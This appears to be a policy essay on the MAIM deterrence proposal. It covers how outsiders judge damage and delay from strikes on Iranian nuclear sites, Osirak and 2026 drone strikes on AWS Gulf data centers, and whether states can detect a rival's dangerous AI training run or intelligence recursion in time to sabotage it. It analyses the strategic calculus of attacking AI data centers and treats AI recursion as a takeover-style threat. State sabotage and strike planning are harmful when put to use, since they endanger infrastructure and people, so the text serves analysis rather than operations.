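|---|---|---|
| DIA | A few months | Delay to the nuclear program |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | "Severely damaged" | Damage, not delay |
| Tulsi Gabbard, director of national intelligence | Years | Time to rebuild the three bombed sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Delay to Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons |
| Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell | One to two years | Delay to the nuclear program |

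The DIA had labeled its estimate "low confidence" and was still gathering intelligence, according to Nextgov's *US strikes didn’t fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025). Just Security notes that a full damage assessment usually takes weeks. Nextgov's *Fresh evidence shows Iran’s nuclear program was ‘severely damaged,’ CIA director says* (2025) reports that Ratcliffe cited new evidence, but the public could not examine it. President Trump had already announced that the sites were "obliterated", so the officials who contradicted the DIA were also defending their own government's decision.

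Some of the estimates are compatible, because Iran might need years to rebuild three large plants but only months to set up a small one with surviving centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association, unnamed officials told CNN that the centrifuges were "largely intact", while The Times of Israel's *American strikes only set Iran’s nuclear program back by months* (2025) says only that some were. The Israeli commission said the setback could last indefinitely if Iran had no access to nuclear material, but nobody outside Iran could account for its enriched uranium.

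By late 2026 the physical damage to Iran's known enrichment plants was fairly clear, but the effect on the program was not. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium for a year and a half, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record from visits, seals and cameras that lets inspectors say where material is without measuring it again each time. Once the record breaks, they have to find the uranium and measure it again. In the previous quarter, they had inspected only one site in Iran, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

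The original dispute may never be settled. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that the second campaign, which began in February 2026, damaged nuclear facilities again. It came only eight months after the first strikes. Even if Iran enriched no uranium in that time, outsiders could not tell whether it was unable to or had chosen not to, and any delay after February could be the result of either campaign.

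### The argument over Osirak

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq never replaced it. Nobody disputes the damage, but people have argued for more than forty years about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb.

Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq lost its route to plutonium and still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during that war, later gave a satellite photograph of the ruins to the man who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981. In a note on the photograph, Cheney thanked him for making the American job "much easier".

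Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) challenged this view in *Revisiting Osirak*, using Iraqi sources unavailable to earlier writers. She argued that the raid triggered a new, secret weapons program. Iraq had been exploring its options, but the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French staff and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein gave the scientists much more money and a clear goal. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the raid also delayed Iraq, since enriching uranium was a harder route. Even so, a badly run program had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon ten years later.

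The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without the raid. If Iraq would have used the reactor to build a bomb by the late 1980s, Israel gained several years. If the project would have drifted, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The Gulf War then interrupted the program, so nobody can compare finishing dates. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes the second possibility more plausible than it looked in 1991, but it could be obtained only after thirty years and the fall of the Iraqi government.

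Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011) compared a wider set of cases, including wartime attacks, in *Attacking the Atom*. They found that some attacks had slowed the target's program, but doubted that the conditions behind those successes would recur. There are too few attacks for an average delay to mean much, and wartime cases are especially hard to interpret. In Iraq after 1991, for example, UN inspectors dismantled much of what the bombing had missed, so the program's end is poor evidence of the bombing's effect. Governments also tend to attack programs they think they can damage, which would make attacks look more effective than they would be against a random target.

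### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Until 2026 there was little evidence about what happens when a state attacks a large commercial data center, but one case is now well documented. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain. Its statement, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), lists structural damage, loss of power and water damage from fighting the fires. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, saying that Amazon supported the US military.

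AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers that are meant to fail independently. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. Public estimates of the recovery time kept growing.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS expected or reported |
|---|---|
| March 1 | "Several hours" to reconnect the first zone |
| March 2 | At least a day |
| March 3 | A "prolonged" recovery |
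| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | Some data permanently lost, with services still not fully restored |

404 Media quotes the first estimate, which came while firefighters had the power switched off and AWS had said only that "objects" had struck the building. Two of the next three come from *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the incident log of MongoDB, a database company that runs its service on Amazon's machines. Amazon, which owns the buildings, was wrong by a factor of hundreds, although later attacks explain part of the gap. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported a new disruption in Bahrain on March 24, and Iran claimed missile strikes on two sites there in July.

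*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that, more than six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what the services were designed to withstand. AWS was still replacing equipment and promised an update "in the coming months".

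AWS said that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, rather than wait for repairs. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) shows that the software company had a read-only version of part of its service running elsewhere within about a day and a half of the first strike. MongoDB told customers on March 2 that those with copies in other regions might notice little or no disruption.

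Customers who relied on Bahrain alone had a few weeks to leave. MongoDB began recommending in early March that customers move, but by April 1 it was reporting that databases there no longer worked and that customers could neither move them nor restore them from backups.

### What outsiders could see in the Gulf

Satellite images were harder to get than usual. Planet Labs, whose pictures journalists often use, first delayed its images of the region by two weeks. It then indefinitely withheld images from March 9 onward, after the US government asked all providers to do so, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how open-source investigators kept working despite the restrictions.

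When Iran claimed the July strikes on Amazon data centers, the detailed pictures of the damage came from an Iranian state-backed news agency. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that Bloomberg compared these pictures with coarser Sentinel-2 images. Adam Farrar, a Bloomberg analyst with a background in geospatial intelligence, found evidence of damage at both sites but could not tell how extensive it was. Amazon declined to comment.

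Better pictures would have shown the extent of the physical damage but left the functional damage unclear. MongoDB's databases in Bahrain had been down since at least April 1, so someone who looked only at the July images could easily have concluded that the missiles shut down a service that had stopped working more than three months earlier.

The most useful evidence came from AWS and its customers, but even that was easy to misread. Pingoru, which tracks the status pages of cloud companies, lists the incident as resolved on April 21, nine days before AWS said recovery would take several more months. MongoDB marked its own incident as resolved on September 3 to make its status page more pleasant to use, but explained that the problem was continuing.

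Nothing in these disclosures indicates that anyone was training a frontier model at the damaged sites. The case is good evidence of how long repairs can take in a war zone and how cloud customers respond, but weaker evidence about a large training run, which needs many more chips in one place than an ordinary customer does. A secret government project would also have no customers to inform, so outsiders would lack the disclosures that were their main source of information about the damage in the Gulf.

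### Recovery after accidental fires

Accidents provide a few more recovery times, without the complication of repeated attacks.

| Fire | What happened | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, France, 2021 | One of OVHcloud's buildings burned down and a second was partly damaged | Customers moved to other sites, but some without backups lost data for good |
| Pangyo, South Korea, 2022 | The fire cut off power to the servers of Kakao, the country's main messaging company | Kakao restored all its services in a little over five days |
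| Daejeon, South Korea, 2025 | The fire destroyed part of the government data center | The government took about three months to restore all the affected systems |

The range from five days to three months, or to more than six months in the Gulf, depends heavily on whether the servers survive. These are mostly the times it took to restore services, often on other machines, rather than to repair buildings. In Daejeon, the South Korean government lost about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files because it had no outside backup. That is roughly 90 times the size of a checkpoint of DeepSeek's V3, so a developer would find it much easier to keep a spare copy of a training run than the government would have found it to back up those files.

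### Whether the run survived

After an attack on a training site, an observer could probably see burned halls and broken cooling equipment, but would find it harder to judge whether the chips survived. Smoke and water can ruin servers in a hall that looks undamaged, and the owner might have to test them one by one to learn which still work. Trucks leaving the site might be carrying scrap or thousands of working chips. The IAEA had the same difficulty with the vehicles outside the tunnels at Isfahan.

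The observer also couldn't tell from outside whether the developer had kept a recent checkpoint somewhere else. Having one might limit the loss to a few hours of work, but without one the developer would have to start the run again. If the run had already finished, the observer would need to know whether copies of the weights existed elsewhere.

An attacker also could not easily tell whether the run had resumed. A thermal image might show the damaged site going cold, but the developer would probably move the job to a site that was already running, and that site's roof would look no warmer than before. The attacker might have to wait for the next model to appear, which might never happen.

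The developer's own statements would not establish how much damage or delay the attack had caused. The developer might exaggerate its losses to avoid a second strike, or deny them to make the first strike look pointless. Amazon's first estimates of its recovery time were far too short, even though it had no such military reason to mislead anyone.

### Estimating the delay to a run

A simple formula shows how much depends on these unknowns:

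delay = time to restore or replace the lost capacity − time saved by moving the job to spare capacity

Suppose a run should take 90 days and an attack destroys the cluster on day 60, with 30 days of work left. Restoring the cluster would take 180 days, which is optimistic by the standard of the Gulf. The developer has an up-to-date checkpoint at another site. (All these numbers are assumptions for illustration.)

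Suppose an attack stops a rival's training run with 30 days of work left and puts the site out of use for 180 days. If the rival has no spare chips, it waits and the run finishes 180 days late. If it can resume after 10 days on spare chips that work at half the original speed, the remaining work takes 60 days instead of 30. The run then finishes 70 days after the attack, which is 40 days late and 140 days sooner than if the rival had waited.

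| Spare capacity | Time to restore | Time saved by moving | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 0 days | 180 days |
| Quarter speed, after 30 days | 180 days | 60 days | 120 days |
| Half speed, after 10 days | 180 days | 140 days | 40 days |
| Full speed, after 3 days | 180 days | 177 days | 3 days |

If the attack also destroyed the only checkpoint, the developer would have to repeat the first 60 days of work. That would raise the delay from 180 to 240 days with no spare chips, and from 40 to 160 days if the developer finished the run at half speed. The same ruined building could therefore mean a delay of three days or eight months. Good photographs would help the attacker estimate the time to restore, but would reveal almost nothing about the time saved.

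The half-speed case seems realistic for a large developer, because it normally uses most of its research computing for work other than the final run. It seems less realistic for a developer with only one big cluster. Outside capacity may also be hard to find. Justin Copie, who heads a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is.

An attack that delays a training run only briefly can still set back the developer's wider program, because the developer may have to take replacement chips from other work. If it takes them from experiments, the next model may be late even if this one is almost on time. An attacker that cared about the wider program would have to estimate the developer's total computing capacity and how fast it was growing.

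Suppose a developer's total computing capacity is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the recent growth rate of worldwide quarterly chip sales, and deliveries continue on schedule after an attack. If the developer permanently lost a tenth of its capacity, it would regain its old total in about five and a half weeks. If it lost half, it would need a little over five months. In both cases it would still have less capacity than if nobody had attacked it, and an undamaged competitor would have kept growing in the meantime.

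## Arguments over whether rivals can see enough to act

MAIM is a deterrence proposal, so it is supposed to work without anyone attacking a data center. A state would hold back from racing to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, because it expected rivals to notice the project and sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that rivals would notice because the biggest projects need data centers that are hard to hide, spying on developers is comparatively easy, and states can learn to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable uses such as consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, added that frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most developers is "remarkably lax".

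Critics mostly accept that large data centers are visible, but they doubt that a state could recognize a dangerous project in time. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, described four problems. Chips and data centers may be poor measures of progress, because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data could matter just as much. A breakthrough could come faster than agencies can detect it. AI development is spread over many developers and sites, and spying on it could itself provoke a conflict. Arnold expects errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was pulling ahead and sabotage the wrong thing. It might also miss a powerful new model design and respond too late.

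Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, had raised similar objections. Mazarr restated them in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that there is no obvious threshold for an attack and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, which in nuclear deterrence is an unmistakable event that the other side can see coming.

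Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear comparison is unhelpful because MAIM relies on prevention, not retaliation, so the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. That is a good answer to the objection about attribution, but it makes the problem of visibility worse, because a state acting preventively has to judge what is about to happen rather than respond to something that has already happened.

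They also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives this some support. In its simplest model, a single round between the United States and China, both sides sabotage each other even though they would grow faster by cooperating. But this model is a prisoner's dilemma, so its payoffs guarantee that kind of result.

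### The 25 percent estimate

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has republished an estimate of about 25 percent for the chance that MAIM will operate as a description of events. The number is one researcher's. In December 2025, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumed that the United States was ahead and multiplied three personal probabilities:

- 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
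- 60 percent that, if so, China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months
- 60 percent that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 gives a 25.2 percent estimated chance that these dynamics slow AI development by six months or more. This is not an estimate of whether the resulting standoff would last or whether China could see enough to act. Delaney gives visibility as one of several reasons for the 70 percent, arguing that China will watch American developers closely and that progress will probably be slow enough to notice. But Delaney also notes that spies can report on current work much more easily than anyone can predict the effects of an unprecedented technology.

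The result is also sensitive to small changes in the three probabilities. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15 percent, and raising each by ten points gives 39 percent.

### Suspicion or certainty

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly points out that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no country would respond.

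In both examples, the defender is vague about its response but can see what its rival has done. The United States would know that its power grid had gone down, and NATO has radar. With AI, the defender may not know whether its rival has done anything. That uncertainty doesn't help the defender in the way that ambiguity about where it draws the line can.

A simple inequality shows why. Suppose a state would gain G by racing and lose C if a rival attacked it. Restraint is the better choice if

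(p<sub>race</sub> − p<sub>restraint</sub>) × C > G

where the two probabilities are its chances of being attacked if it races and if it doesn't. If they are 60 and 10 percent, an attack has to cost only a little more than twice what racing would gain. If the rival sees so poorly that they are 60 and 50 percent, the attack has to cost more than ten times as much. A state that expects to be attacked almost as often when it is innocent has little reason to be innocent.

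The RAND researchers also object, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can apply to especially risky methods instead of all AI development, so a state could keep its program by choosing a safer method. But this works only if outsiders can tell which method the state is using, which is much harder to observe than the program's size.

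How sure a state should be before it acts depends on the action. Leaving aside the risk of war that even a correct attack would bring, a state that thinks hitting a harmless site is four times as bad as missing a decisive run should be at least 80 percent sure before attacking. A much lower probability might be enough for covert interference that does little harm if misdirected. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both programs but never stopped either.

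The same arithmetic explains why the critics fear that states would attack too readily. Leaders who believe that missing a decisive run would mean permanent subjugation might consider a miss ten times as bad as a mistaken attack. They would then attack at any probability above about 9 percent, which is barely more than the 8 percent that a single indicator gave in the example of 1,000 data centers. Proponents who describe the stakes as total therefore imply that states would act on very weak evidence.

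### A line that outsiders could observe

The main red line that proponents suggest is the intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja count only "fully autonomous AI research and development" as a recursion, not AI that merely helps human researchers. MIRI quotes Hendrycks as saying that a recursion would probably take months and be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

The definition is reasonably clear, but it depends on how much humans still decide. Thousands of AI systems assisting researchers could use the same chips and power as thousands working alone. Satellites and power meters would not show the difference, though staff or internal records might.

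A developer could also approach the line gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing", where each step is too small to justify an attack. MIRI expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly, and adds that even a finished model can improve with more training or better tools. A spy who saw the finished model's test results might still not know how close it was to doing research alone.

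Mazarr doubts there will be a single decisive moment and expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps, reach some fields long before others, and often take years to produce practical advantages. If that is right, missing one training run matters less and attacking over one makes less sense. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Better surveillance of today's data centers can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how AI will develop.

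*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, proposes that the United States set thresholds for Chinese AI based on what it can do, such as run a cyber campaign by itself, rather than on how far it trails American models. It also calls for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. By June 2026 the department had published only three such assessments, after delays of weeks or months.

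Remler proposes these thresholds as a guide for testing, warnings and policy, not as triggers for an attack. They would be easier to apply than a ban on recursion because analysts can download and test many Chinese models. But by the time analysts can download a model, anyone else can too, and destroying the data center would not remove the copies.

### A trigger based on computing power

Computing power is easier to see than research methods, so a state might treat any site above a certain size as a threat. Arnold's objection that algorithms matter as much as chips can be tested step by step against that rule.

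1. What a model can do depends on the amount of computing used to train it and on how efficiently the developer uses that computing.
2. The attacker sees the computing but has to guess the efficiency. If the developer is more efficient than the attacker assumes, a dangerous run can fit into a site below the trigger, and the attacker misses it.
3. Efficiency improves. At the threefold annual rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 33,000 in a year and 11,000 in two.
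4. Meanwhile the number of large sites grows, and most of them do ordinary work, so the trigger also raises more false alarms.

Suppose a rival has one dangerous project. Today it needs a site with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the rival has 4 of those. In two years the rival has 20 sites of that size and another 40 with between 11,000 and 100,000, and the project is equally likely to be in any of the 60. (The numbers of sites are invented.)

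| Trigger, in H100-equivalents | Sites flagged | Harmless sites flagged | Chance of missing the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, today | 4 | 3 | 0 percent |
| 100,000, in two years | 20 | 19 or 20 | 67 percent |
| 11,000, in two years | 60 | 59 | 0 percent |

A fixed trigger produces more misses and more false alarms over time. Lowering it as algorithms improve prevents the misses but makes every sizable data center suspicious. False alarms outnumber misses in each row because there are many ordinary sites and only one dangerous project.

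The misses matter most to an attacker that fears a particular capability. An attacker that fears losing the overall lead could limit its search to the biggest sites, but 20 sites would still be suspect. Arnold is therefore right that computing power is not a sufficient trigger for action, though it still helps narrow the search.

MIRI suggests removing the false alarms by drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Every site above the limit would then be a violation, so nobody would have to work out what it was being used for. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. States would also have to give up sites they already use. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, with about a million H100-equivalents, would presumably be far over any such limit.

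### Warning before the result can be copied

Arnold worries about a "fast takeoff", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described as taking minutes, hours or days. No intelligence agency could identify a project and obtain a political decision that quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to react. MIRI is less confident about the speed and points out that a recursion is the last chance to react, which leaves little room for delay or error.

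Even if recursive self-improvement takes months, an attacker may not have enough time to respond. Analysts needed years to identify the Syrian reactor, and the response windows in Gan's model shrink to a few months as chip stocks grow. The attacker would also have less time than the whole period of self-improvement, because its window starts only when it becomes confident enough to act.

An attack late in a recursion would leave the rival with copies of its latest model, but it could still slow the research if the rival needed the destroyed chips to continue.

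The state that is behind also has the option of copying its rival's models. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney online, argued that stealing a rival's weights is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Delaney agrees that a state able to steal models late in the race may see no need to attack, but adds that China might have too few chips to keep up even with the same models.

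### Better observation and the temptation to attack

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps and Brundage disagree about what makes the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) dangerous. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people at most important tasks. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Brundage replies that speed makes developers careless, and warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

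Clearer information about a rival's project would calm unfounded fears but could confirm well-founded ones. Since most suspected projects would probably be harmless, accurate information about their purpose should prevent more attacks than it causes. Accurate information about their location, however, makes an attack easier without making it any more justified. Satellites mostly reveal location, so a state could learn where to strike long before it had enough information to decide whether it should.

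Leaders' beliefs also matter more than the facts, as Mueller emphasizes in the same volume. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, saw little sign that either government expected a sudden, decisive defeat in AI. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A Chinese agency could therefore watch an American project closely and still not consider it a threat.

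Mazarr would replace MAIM with promises not to attack, better intelligence about rivals' programs, continued investment in AI and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Resilience makes a mistaken attack less tempting by reducing what the attacker could gain. But Mazarr's version includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure. If both countries did that, each would find it harder to get the intelligence the plan also calls for. Spare capacity and backups would provide resilience without this drawback.

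Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, write that a rival would give "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions if it hardened its project and refused demands for transparency. That inference is risky because a developer protecting its weights from criminals would take many of the same precautions. American analysts made a similar mistake when they read Iraq's lack of visible weapons as proof of concealment. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could also use secrecy to deter an attack, because a rival would struggle to judge where and how to strike.

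### Openness as protection against error

A state with a harmless project could try to prove that the project is harmless. In the inequality above, such openness reduces p<sub>restraint</sub>, the chance of being attacked while holding back. This protects that state and makes restraint more attractive, so even a state that relies on threats should want its rivals to be able to prove their projects are harmless.

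In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring that could tell them apart would expose military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. This might help a rival identify a weapon, but it would be less help in identifying a decisive training run, which a commercial developer could carry out on ordinary chips.

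Openness about declared sites also can't rule out hidden ones, as inspectors found in Iraq, and it could help an attacker if it included floor plans or schedules. A state might do better to let outsiders test its new models and to disclose how much of its AI research is automated. Both kinds of information bear directly on the danger and are of little use for planning a strike.

A state could also try to reassure rivals about how it would use a powerful model. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten other nations' survival. They note that rivals might attack out of fear even if AI could never give the United States that power. Delaney doubts that a promise made beforehand could bind a country that had become overwhelmingly powerful. As a possible safeguard, Delaney mentions building a rule into American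 models that forbids them to help overthrow foreign governments and requires them to block attempts to build a model without the rule. China would need deep access to the models and their training to verify the rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose demanding inspections under threat of sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat needs a red line that outsiders can monitor, and they can't monitor it until they have the inspections. A state could avoid this problem by making refusal of inspections the red line, since outsiders can easily see whether a rival has let inspectors into a large, known data center. But this would mean threatening sites that may be entirely harmless, and MIRI expects states to resist such demands as blackmail. A state that opened its sites voluntarily would avoid the threat, but it would have no guarantee that its rival would open its own.
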